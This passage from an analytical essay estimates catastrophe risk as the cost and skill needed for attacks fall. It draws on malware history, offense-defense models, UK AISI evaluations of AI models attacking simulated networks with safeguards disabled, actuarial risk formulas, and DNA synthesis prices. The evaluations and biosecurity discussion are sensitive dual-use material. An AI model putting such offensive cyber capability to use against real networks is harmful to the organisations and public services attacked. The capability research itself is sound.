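These figures are rough. Shovelain and Turchin's paper is an unfinished draft, and its exponent comes from one country. Five halvings of the price would multiply the number of buyers by 32 with an exponent of 1, and by 1,024 with an exponent of 2. The Pareto distribution also doesn't hold at low prices, because halving the price of something nearly everyone can already afford adds few buyers. Buyers also don't necessarily have the ability to cause a catastrophe.

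### Moore's law and the spread of malware

Computing has already gone through this process. Chyba noted in 2006 that, because of Moore's law, a single laptop held more computing power than whole halls of mainframes once had. The doubling has slowed since. In 2015 Intel's chief executive put the interval at about two and a half years, rather than the 18 months usually quoted. But AI chips kept getting better value at the rate Pilz and colleagues give, partly through specialised design.

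The slowdown has not held back computer crime, because computers have long been cheap enough for attackers to buy. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that got into roughly 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The US General Accounting Office estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Morris had to write his own program, but the skill required fell once unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, could copy programs written by others.

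A computing student in the Philippines wrote the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000, and estimates of its damage reach several billion dollars. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Estimates of its cost go up to about $4 billion. A month later NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

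The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so neither attack shows what a small group can do. But both relied on attack code that the US National Security Agency had written and somebody had published online, which made the hardest part available to anyone.

This history offers several quantities to fit, and they give different answers.

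| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | – | – | 18 months, then slower |
| New malicious programs | About 1,000 a year around 1990 | About a million a day around 2015 | 16 months |
| Damage from one outbreak | At most $10 million in 1988 | $10 billion in 2017 | 35 months |

Shovelain and Turchin's counts of malicious programs grew about as fast as Moore's law, but most new malware consists of slight variants that software generates automatically, so the count is a weak measure of danger. Damage is a much better measure, but the data are poor. Using the low estimate for the Morris worm shortens the doubling time for damage from 35 months to 21. If ILOVEYOU did cost several billion dollars, most of the growth had happened by 2000.

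Even the largest of these attacks fell far short of a catastrophe. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, about 1/8,000 of world output in 2017. To meet Bostrom's economic criterion for a catastrophe, losses would have to equal more than 4,000 NotPetyas a year for over a decade.

### Why cheap attack tools have not caused a catastrophe

Patching is only part of the answer. Copied attack code depends on a known flaw, so it stops working against anyone who installs the fix. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the worm appeared, but many organisations had not installed it.

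Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled attacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. They found that rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and helps the defender once investment is high enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that this happens because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed system has only a finite number of flaws.

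Suppose a program has ten flaws, and a defender and an attacker search for them independently, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw she finds, and the attacker succeeds if he finds at least one that she missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
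| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search a little, the attacker rarely finds anything. When both search moderately, the attacker almost always finds something the defender missed. When both search very thoroughly, the defender has fixed nearly everything first.

Real software is less favourable to defenders. Programmers keep adding code that contains new flaws, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the advantage across the whole system for decades. This is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, because a bank with a large security budget may be on the defender's side of the curve while a small hospital is in the middle, and attackers can choose the hospital. The Lawfare article recommends favouring defences that protect many users at once.

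Defenders also have an advantage that grows with the number of barriers. If an attack must get past several independent barriers and has a one-in-ten chance against each, one extra barrier cancels out a tenfold rise in the number of attacks. A defender who adds barriers at a steady pace can therefore keep up with exponential growth in attacks. This no longer holds if one flaw lets an attacker past several barriers at once.

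These factors affect how often attacks succeed, but NotPetya succeeded and still fell far short of a catastrophe. Recovery explains more of why the harm was limited. The shipping company Maersk, one of the worst-hit victims, lost between $250 million and $300 million, and its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. People repairing a network can copy software as easily as the people attacking it, so they can restore computers in a way that is impossible with lost lives.

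Motives also limit the damage, at least among criminals. An extortionist needs victims who can pay and a working financial system, so he has no interest in destroying either. This does not explain why vandals and hostile states have done no worse. NotPetya's makers set out to destroy data, and the damage was still one part in 8,000. The main limits therefore seem to be that computers have limited physical reach and are easy to repair. Both limits could weaken as power grids and hospitals come to depend more on networks, and nobody has tested how well a country would recover if many essential services failed together for months.

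### AI and the cost of skill

Patches could keep up with script kiddies, who only reused known attacks. New attacks still needed experts, who are scarce and slow. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* says that most defences assume "attacker scarcity" and warns that AI may end that scarcity. Irregular is a security firm that stands to gain from concern about the threat, but its reasoning is sound, because expert labour has set the minimum cost of a new attack and a capable model could replace that labour.

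The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has been measuring how fast this is happening. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. Staff collect security tasks and either time human experts on them or estimate how long an expert would need. They then find the task length at which a model, limited to processing a fixed amount of text, succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

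In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model changed this estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed far above this trend. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, succeeding every time.

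AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump, partly because the test had run out of hard tasks. The longest took 12 hours, and if a model never fails, there is no way to estimate the longest task it can manage. The research firm Lyptus made a separate estimate with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that giving one model five times the text budget raised its limit from 3.1 hours to 10.5, so the result depends heavily on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

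Task length is only an indirect measure of potential harm. AISI uses a more direct test, "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In its May results, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small corporate network in six of ten attempts, and solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Those networks had no active defences, and the model began with a foothold inside.

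AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

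| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released the two Astra models about ten weeks apart, so the cost appears to have halved in a little over seven weeks. That rate is calculated from only two points and should not be extrapolated. The cost itself is more informative than the rate. Almost anyone in a rich country can afford a few hundred dollars, so the price of running the model is no longer a barrier for this task.

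The test left out several of the remaining barriers to an attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and the systems lacked recent patches. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The $168 is close to the falling part of the cost formula, and the test did not measure the rest. A real attacker would also need a model that would not refuse, a way into the target and a way to stay ahead of its defenders.

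The result may also understate the danger. AISI calls its findings a floor, since the model could do better with a larger budget or human guidance. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

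OpenAI had reached a similar view before the test. In September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that both Astra models now have that rating and that OpenAI puts safeguards on the public versions. Such a designation records a company's judgment that its own model has crossed a line the company set, and it cannot show how fast the threshold is falling.

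The safeguards matter because they preserve the leaders' head start, which looks short. Haigh cites AISI as reporting that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and he expects some open-weight models to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Based on the earlier training costs, a company with $1 million would have waited 3.6 years for a capability that had cost $100 million. The release of open-weight models cuts that wait to months, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

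Defenders are using the time they have to fix flaws. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. In early November 2026, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict this for software whose makers search it very thoroughly, but the fixes don't protect organisations until they install them, and some install them late.

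Later that month the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. So far, the attacks the NCSC has seen show the access effect, with AI spreading existing abilities more widely, and have not involved the original research that AISI observed in the Astra models.

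A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November shows that a government can keep essential services running during an attack. The department took its online services down as a precaution, and they were still down days later, but it kept paying pensions and benefits. The prime minister said that AI tools had enabled the attack but did not describe what the AI had done (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

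## Estimating risk from the number of people able to cause a catastrophe

An analyst who knows a technology's threshold and how fast it is falling can estimate how many actors could cause a catastrophe at a given date. Estimating the risk also requires the probability that a capable actor will try and succeed. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, combined the two quantities in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations although the galaxy has many places where they could arise. He proposed that civilisations discover biotechnology before they can settle other stars, and then destroy themselves with it.

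### A constant number of actors

Suppose that there are E capable actors, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of causing a catastrophe in any one year. One actor gets through a year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − P. All E actors do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and the chance that they do so for y years in a row is

survival = (1 − P)^(E × y).

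The median time to a catastrophe is the value of y at which survival equals one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so

median ≈ ln 2 / (E × P) ≈ 0.7 / (E × P).

E × P is the expected number of catastrophes per year, so a thousand actors with a tiny P pose the same risk as one actor whose P is a thousand times larger. The yearly risk is constant, so a civilisation that has survived a century faces the same risk each year as it did at the start. Half of any large set of civilisations disappear in each median period, and Sotos calculates that only one in 10^24 would remain after 80 periods.

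Nobody can count E directly, so Sotos used as a proxy the number of people who had written five or more papers between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a main subject, which was 179,765. If each of them has one chance in ten million per year of causing a catastrophe (P = 10^−7), the median time to a catastrophe is about 39 years. If the chance is one in a billion (P = 10^−9), the median is about 3,900 years. Sotos had no data for choosing between these values. P also differs from the share of people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, because P includes the chance that a willing person tries in a given year and succeeds.

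The mathematician Joshua Cooper had made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He proposed that any community that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. His model gives a civilisation about 8,000 years before extinction, far longer than 39. But his parameters, as Sotos reports them, imply about a thousand releases in the first year alone, so deaths could pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the population long before extinction.

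### Money, nuclear weapons and unequal actors

Sotos returned to the model in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), where he also considered whether lack of money, rather than lack of training, might prevent most people from causing a catastrophe. On a 2021 list of billionaires, about two dozen people and families had at least $50 billion, 228 had at least $10 billion and 2,755 had at least $1 billion. If those 2,755 were the ones able to cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, the median time until a catastrophe would be 251 years.

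The same list can be used to check the Pareto exponent of 1.59 that Shovelain and Turchin took from American data. About twelve times as many people on it have at least $1 billion as have at least $10 billion, which implies an exponent of about 1.08. At that level of wealth, halving the price of an attack would roughly double the number of possible buyers, whereas an exponent of 1.59 implies that the number would triple.

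In reality, some actors are more dangerous than others. Sotos shows that, as long as nobody's P is above about 0.1, only the sum of all the probabilities matters, so an actor who is three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three actors. If one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, that person would account for almost all of the risk, and the median time to catastrophe would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

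Sotos estimates that two people could trigger a global nuclear catastrophe, and he infers that the total risk is dominated by whichever technology the most people could use to cause a catastrophe. This inference holds only if P is similar across technologies. At P = 10^−7, his 180,000 biologists produce an annual risk of 1.8 per cent. Two national leaders would produce the same risk if each had a 0.9 per cent chance per year of starting a nuclear war.

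Sotos's title refers to his further conclusion that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in virtually every field) might change little. Adding one more actor, human or machine, to 3,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation would shorten its median survival time by 28 days, and adding one to 30,000 such people would shorten it by less than seven hours. But the new actor adds the same yearly risk in both cases, and the loss is smaller in the second only because the median was already shorter. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance per year, equivalent to 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to 3,000 of them would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. His conclusion therefore holds only if tens of thousands of people can already end civilisation.

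### When the number of actors grows

Sotos held E constant. Shovelain and Turchin object that a technological civilisation either keeps developing or runs short of resources, so a fixed number of actors is unrealistic. Suppose instead that E grows at a continuous rate r, so that there are E × e^(rt) capable actors after t years. A doubling time of T years corresponds to r = ln 2 / T. Adding up the expected catastrophes over t years gives

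(E × P / r) × (e^(rt) − 1).

The chance of survival is e raised to minus this total, so survival reaches one half when the total reaches ln 2. Solving for t gives

median = (1/r) × ln(1 + r × ln 2 / (E × P)).

The table shows the median for a starting E of 100.

| Number of capable actors | P = 10^−5 | P = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 693 years | 6,931 years |
| Doubles every four years | 28 years | 41 years |
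| Doubles every two years | 16 years | 22 years |

With a two-year doubling time and the higher P, about 24,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe by the median date. Almost all of the risk comes from people who could not have done so at the start.

Cutting P tenfold makes the median time to a catastrophe ten times longer if E is constant, but adds only about seven years if E doubles every two years, because E rises tenfold in 3.3 doublings and cancels the cut. If E doubles every T years, cutting either E or P by a factor of k adds about T × log₂(k) years. Doubling T from two years to four adds about twelve years in this example, more than the tenfold cut in P.

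A government might lower P through better vetting or deterrence, and could lengthen T through anything that slowed the fall of the threshold. Lengthening T has the larger effect in the formula, but the formula leaves out the difficulty and side effects of each measure. Slowing a whole field might be far harder than vetting its staff, and in biology it could delay medicines. The seven years gained from a tenfold cut in P may also be long enough to develop a defence that changes the growth rate. The two kinds of measure also reinforce each other, because the same cut in P gains about 13 years when the doubling time is four years.

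### When growth stops

E cannot double for ever, if only because the number of people is finite. Suppose that it starts at 100, doubles every two years and levels off at 1,000, with P at 10^−5. E reaches that ceiling after 6.6 years, and the annual risk then stays at 1 per cent. The median time to a catastrophe is about 73 years, compared with 16 if growth continues. Cutting P tenfold raises the median to almost 700 years, nearly the same proportional increase as with a constant E.

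A late ceiling helps much less. If E levels off at 10,000, the median is about 17 years, because the annual risk has already reached about 10 per cent by the time growth stops. A government would have to know roughly where the ceiling lies to benefit from it, and could learn little about that from a price curve that is still falling steadily.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) replaces gradual growth in risk with a single step, from one annual risk before a "time of perils" to a higher one from its start until 2100. The chance of survival is the chance of getting through the first period multiplied by the chance of getting through the second. Delaying the time of perils by a year replaces one year at the higher risk with one at the lower, and each further year of delay is worth about as much. The model suits a sudden discovery better than a steadily falling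 threshold, and it does not assume that risk keeps doubling for decades.

### The "dangerous decade"

The best-known attempt to put growth into Sotos's formula is the 2018 draft by Shovelain and Turchin. They begin with one actor whose P is 10^−5 and calculate the chance of a catastrophe within t years as

1 − 0.99999^(t × e^(0.5t)).

This gives a chance of 1.4 per cent after ten years, 37 per cent after 16 and 98.7 per cent after 20. They call the period in which the chance goes from negligible to overwhelming a "dangerous decade", and say it could start as early as the 2020s.

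The draft still contains its two writers' comments to each other. One question is whether to add the probabilities of separate risks or combine them in another way, and a row of question marks stands in place of one equation. Another is why the general formula multiplies the survival chances of successive years when one could simply insert the growing number of actors into Sotos's equation. That shortcut overstates the risk because it treats everyone capable in the final year as if they had been capable from the beginning. The draft's graph and table use the shortcut.

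They also intend E to double every two years, but e^(0.5t) doubles every 1.4 years. Doubling every two years requires about e^(0.35t). With both errors corrected, the median moves from about 17 years to about 29, and the rise from 1.4 to 98.7 per cent takes a little over 16 years. There is a separate error in the comparison with a constant E, where the table shows a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe after 200 years but the formula gives 18 per cent.

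The central idea still holds after these corrections. If E keeps doubling and the risk is small at first, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in roughly nine doublings, whatever the initial values of E and P. Those values determine when the rise begins, and the doubling time determines how long it lasts. With a doubling time of two years, it lasts about 18 years.

The more alarming result also includes the performance effect, so P grows along with E, and catastrophe becomes almost inevitable within a single doubling. But this comes from an arbitrary choice of formula. In it, a single actor's P starts at about one in 6,000 and passes 1, which is impossible for a probability, before the end of the third year. One commenter asks whether the formula should prevent that.

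Shovelain and Turchin also raise the possibility that a smaller catastrophe would halt technological progress before a larger one became possible, which would limit E. According to a note posted with their draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, work on it had stopped in 2018. The co-author who posted it now ranked AI and drone warfare above other risks, but still believed that accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially.

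### Authors, attempts and successes

Sotos's proxy for E is probably much too high. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques shows that a person has relevant training, but the count presumably includes many people who work on crops or fruit flies. But it misses technicians and company scientists who do not publish. In the sieve for estimating thresholds, most of the people counted pass the step for written knowledge, but they might fail on tacit knowledge, material or concealment. Any estimate of how many would fail depends on the evidence about biological skill.

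Suppose that only one author in a thousand is really capable, so that E is 180. With P at 10^−7 and a constant E, the median rises from 39 years to 39,000. If E doubles every two years, however, the median rises only from about 8 years to about 27, so a thousandfold error in E changes it by only about 20 years. The result then depends mainly on the growth rate, which nobody has measured for people who meet every requirement.

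P is just as uncertain. It is the chance that a capable actor tries in a given year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one capable actor in 10,000 tries each year and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, P is 10^−7. If both guesses are ten times lower, P is 10^−9, and the median for Sotos's 179,765 authors rises from 39 years to 3,900.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly calculates expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage. Five stages with an even chance each would give a success rate of about 3 per cent. If an attacker can choose between several routes through a stage, the chance of passing it is higher than for any one route, so an analyst who considers only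 one will underestimate the risk.

They found the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate, and described the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era as "effectively zero". That is good evidence that E × P has been low, but it does not show which factor kept it low. A falling threshold would weaken the protection most if that factor was E.

### Shared causes and changing defences

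The formula also treats actors as independent. If 100 actors each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent if they act independently, but only 1 per cent if they all respond to the same trigger and would succeed or fail together. For a given P, assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a first catastrophe.

Shared causes are still dangerous, because they can raise P for many actors at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more frequent non-great-power wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mostly through more attempts and a higher success rate. These ratings are expert judgements, made with only low to moderate confidence. If they are right, the risk is concentrated in periods of frequent war, and an estimate of P from calm years will be too low for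 those periods. E can also jump when somebody publishes a method or tool that thousands of people can use.

A vaccine that kept deaths below 15 per cent of the population would reduce E, because some actors could no longer cause a catastrophe as Bostrom defines it. Growth rates subtract, so if cheaper technology alone would double E every two years and better defences alone would halve it every four, E doubles every four years. In the example with 100 actors and a P of 10^−5, this increases the median time to catastrophe from 16 years to 28. If defences improved fast enough for E to halve every four years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only 0.6 per cent.

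Neither model includes this possibility. Sotos expects defence in biology to lag, because a disease can spread before anyone makes a countermeasure and an attacker can pick one kind of attack while defenders must prepare for all of them. These are reasonable arguments that defence is harder, but they do not establish how fast it can improve.

### Two kinds of doubt about P

"P varies" can mean that actors differ from one another or that nobody knows their shared typical value, and these two kinds of variation have opposite effects on the estimated probability of survival.

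For the same average risk per actor, differences between actors slightly lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If 100 actors each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of getting through the year without one is 36.6 per cent. If half of them have no chance of causing one and the other half have a 2 per cent chance, it is 36.4 per cent.

Uncertainty about a P that all actors share raises the expected chance of survival, often by a lot. Suppose that P for Sotos's 179,765 authors is equally likely to be 10^−6 or 10^−9. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives a 3 per cent chance of surviving 39 years. But survival is almost impossible if P is 10^−6 and 99 per cent likely if P is 10^−9, so the correct figure is about 50 per cent. The average misleads because the chance of survival can't fall below zero, so raising an already high P barely reduces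 it, while a very low P makes survival almost certain.

*SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog post about a paper on the Fermi paradox, describes the same effect in estimates of alien life. Multiplying a best guess for each factor gave less than one chance in a million billion billion billion that humans are alone in the galaxy. The paper instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from the range of researchers' estimates, and often got an empty galaxy.

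In this example, an expected survival of 50 per cent means an even chance that we live in a world where catastrophe is close to certain, so it should not reassure us. This uncertainty makes information about P very valuable.

The answer also depends on the range of values the analyst allows. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) treats the fraction of civilisations that survive a given threat as equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Before any other evidence, the expected chance of survival is then one half for each threat and 2^−N for N independent threats, or about 3 per cent for five. This is an honest way to express ignorance, but the result depends on how the analyst counts threats. Counting natural and engineered versions of one disease separately would halve the estimated chance of survival, even though the actual danger would be the same.

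Willingness may also be a lasting trait, whereas Sotos's formula gives every actor a new chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If one capable person in a million is permanently willing and everyone else never is, a group of 180,000 has an 84 per cent chance of containing no willing person. The risk from that group would then never approach certainty, however long it lasted, although newcomers would add to the risk.

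### What a period without catastrophe can rule out

The only direct evidence about E × P is that no such catastrophe has happened so far. We can assume, in Sotos's favor, that 180,000 people have been able to cause one for ten years.

| P | Chance of ten years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 17 per cent |
| 10^−7 | 84 per cent |
| 10^−9 | 99.8 per cent |

Ten years without a catastrophe are evidence against a P of 10^−6 but do not rule it out. An analyst who initially thought 10^−6 and 10^−9 equally likely should now give 10^−6 a probability of about 14 per cent. The same ten years provide little evidence for choosing between 10^−7 and 10^−9, although the median wait for a catastrophe is 39 years at 10^−7 and 3,900 years at 10^−9.

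As a rule of thumb, if no event occurs in t years, an analyst can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any constant annual risk above about 3/t. Ten years without an event exclude only risks above 30 per cent per year. Rejecting a P of 10^−7 for 180,000 people would take about 167 years. Even the 81 years since 1945 without a global nuclear war exclude only a constant annual risk above about 4 per cent, and at a risk just below that, the median wait for a war would be less than 20 years. Failed attempts would be more informative than the absence of events, because they should be more common than successes and would help to separate the attempt rate from the success rate.

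The past is even less informative when E is growing. If there are 100 actors at first, P is 10^−5 and E doubles every two years, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 91 per cent, but the cumulative chance of a catastrophe exceeds 50 per cent within another six years. Once E has doubled several times, the next doubling period adds roughly as much risk as all the earlier ones combined.

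A long enough period without a catastrophe can still be evidence against a particular forecast. The dates in Shovelain and Turchin's table, which they offer only as an illustration, imply a 37 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2026. Reaching 2026 without one is weak evidence against those dates, because they imply a 63 per cent chance of doing so. Reaching 2030 without one would be much stronger evidence, because they imply only a 1.3 per cent chance of that.

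## Testing synthetic biology against both criteria

In synthetic biology, a branch of biotechnology, people design and build genes, biological parts or whole organisms, often starting from machine-written DNA. It is the usual example of a technology that is both exponential and low-threshold. Price records since the 1990s show how fast its tools have become cheaper. It is harder to establish what people can do with them, and the evidence consists of a few weapons programmes, some experiments by specialists and one large trial with beginners.

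### The price of reading and writing DNA

DNA carries instructions as a sequence of chemical units called bases. Biologists call reading this sequence "sequencing" and writing a new one "synthesis", and suppliers often price the work by the base.

The physicist Robert Carlson began measuring the field in 2000, when he had to telephone laboratories to ask how much time and effort their work took. He published his first curves in a 2003 paper. One reviewer objected that he was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". The objection was fair because nobody had collected such data. The curves are now named after Carlson, but Carlson (2022) insists that they are only data, not a law of nature, and that prices may sometimes rise.

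In Carlson's records, one person using commercial machines could write 200 bases a day in 1990 and 138,000 in 2000. That 690-fold increase, a doubling every 13 months, fits Chyba's figure of more than 500-fold for the same decade. By 2007 the number had reached 2.5 million, so the doubling time had lengthened to 20 months. The record ends there, and according to synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), no manufacturer has released performance figures for a new synthesis machine since 2008. Carlson is sure that DNA companies' private machines have become much faster, but outsiders can't check by how much.

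Chyba cites two virus syntheses, made within a year of each other, in which the time required fell from three years to two weeks. The pair is a poor guide to the rate of progress, because it implies that the time halves about every two months. At that rate, a third team in 2004 would have needed only about four hours.

Reading DNA has the strongest claim to be exponential. America's National Human Genome Research Institute tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds, counting labour, materials and machines but not the later analysis of the data. It found that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in 2022, halving every 15 months on average. The decline accelerated sharply in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines, and had flattened out by 2014. Carlson, writing on his website synthesis.cc (2014), blamed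 a lack of competition, which gave the leading manufacturer, Illumina, no reason to cut its prices.

Competitors have since entered the market. In February 2025 Ultima Genomics offered an $80 genome (Ultima Genomics 2025), and in October 2026 it announced a $60 one (Ultima Genomics 2026). At that rate, the price would halve about every four years. The $60 figure is the company's own claim and appears to cover only consumables. Ultima's larger machine costs $1.25 million and can read 60,000 genomes a year. If used at full capacity for three years, the machine would add only about $7 to the cost of each genome, but a laboratory that read 100 genomes in that time would pay $12,500 per genome for the machine alone. PacBio (2026) lists a price of $345 per genome for its rival method, which reads longer stretches of DNA at a time.

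Short pieces of DNA, by contrast, have barely changed in price for more than a decade. Carlson recorded $0.75 a base in 1995, $0.15 in 2003, $0.07 in 2010 and $0.05 in 2017. *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage*, a 2022 review, gives a range of $0.05 to $0.15. A 2026 promotion, Genewiz's *Lock-in Unbeatable Pricing on Overnight DNA Oligos*, starts at $0.10. These prices are for the older method, which makes at most a few hundred pieces at once. A newer method makes vast numbers of different pieces on a single surface, called an array, in very small volumes. The 2022 review puts its average price at $0.0001 a base, while Carlson's 2025 update reports claims from $0.00001 to $0.001, a hundredfold range that is too wide to fit a trend to.

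The price of whole genes fell very quickly for a time. Carlson's figures are $4 a base in 2003 and $0.02 in 2017, a halving every 22 months. But BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising higher prices in August 2026, from $0.07 to $0.15 a base, with a median of $0.11. Carlson notes that DNA companies have often sold below cost and then gone bankrupt, so his lowest figures may partly reflect a price war. Comparing one company's prices over time avoids some of these problems. Twist Bioscience's 2020 prospectus, in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, gives a standard price of $0.07 a base for its cheaper grade of gene, and Twist was still advertising $0.07 in 2026.

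| What the customer buys | Earlier price | Recent price | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | About $100 million (2001) | $60, consumables only (2026) | Still falling, unevenly |
| Short DNA by the older method, per base | $0.15 (2003) | From $0.10 (2026) | Level since about 2010 |
| Short DNA from arrays, per base | – | $0.00001 to $0.001 (2025) | Unknown |
| Whole genes, per base | $4 (2003) | $0.07 to $0.15 (2026) | Steep fall, then level |

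The price figures for genes are rough. Customers almost never pay the advertised rate, according to BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* (2026). Quality can also improve while the price stays the same. BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* reports that Elegen, a newer supplier, sells a higher grade of gene for $0.07 a base. Twist's prospectus listed that grade at $0.09.

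A plateau can also end. *Developments in the Tools and Methodologies of Synthetic Biology*, a 2014 review, described the cost of DNA synthesis as "relatively stable" and predicted that new technology would lower it. In Carlson's table, the price of a gene then fell more than sevenfold in three years. A claim in 2014 that the exponential era was over would have been wrong by 2017, and the same claim could prove wrong today.

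### Why the price of DNA has stopped mattering much

The threshold may not depend on whether the price of genes starts falling again. Carlson points out that the usual comparison with Moore's law fails because a biologist who has finished a design needs only one copy of the DNA, and living cells can make as many more as she wants. Each generation of computer chips, by contrast, needs more transistors, so cheaper transistors keep making better computers.

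An attacker would therefore need to buy DNA only once, at a small cost. A sequence of 10,000 bases cost $40,000 at Carlson's 2003 price and costs about $1,100 at the 2026 median. Another halving would save $550, which is trivial beside the cost of a laboratory and months of skilled work. In the formula for an attack with one falling cost and several fixed ones, the falling cost is now a very small share of the total.

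This greatly weakens the argument that biotechnology is dangerous because DNA is getting cheaper, but it also means that the plateau is no reason for comfort. Synthetic DNA is only one of the materials a person would need, and suppliers that screen orders can refuse a sale at any price. The remaining question is how much skill the rest of the work takes, and whether that is falling.

### Can automation replace skill?

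Chyba thought automation was reducing the skill biology requires. Chyba and Greninger had earlier given a second reason to expect this decline. New techniques let researchers test enormous numbers of variants of a molecule and keep the ones that work, without knowing in advance which changes to make. This trial and error can replace some of the understanding that earlier biologists needed.

Both arguments are right about individual steps. Someone who buys a gene from a supplier doesn't need to know how to make one. But a person who buys every available shortcut must still connect the steps, notice when one has failed and work out why.

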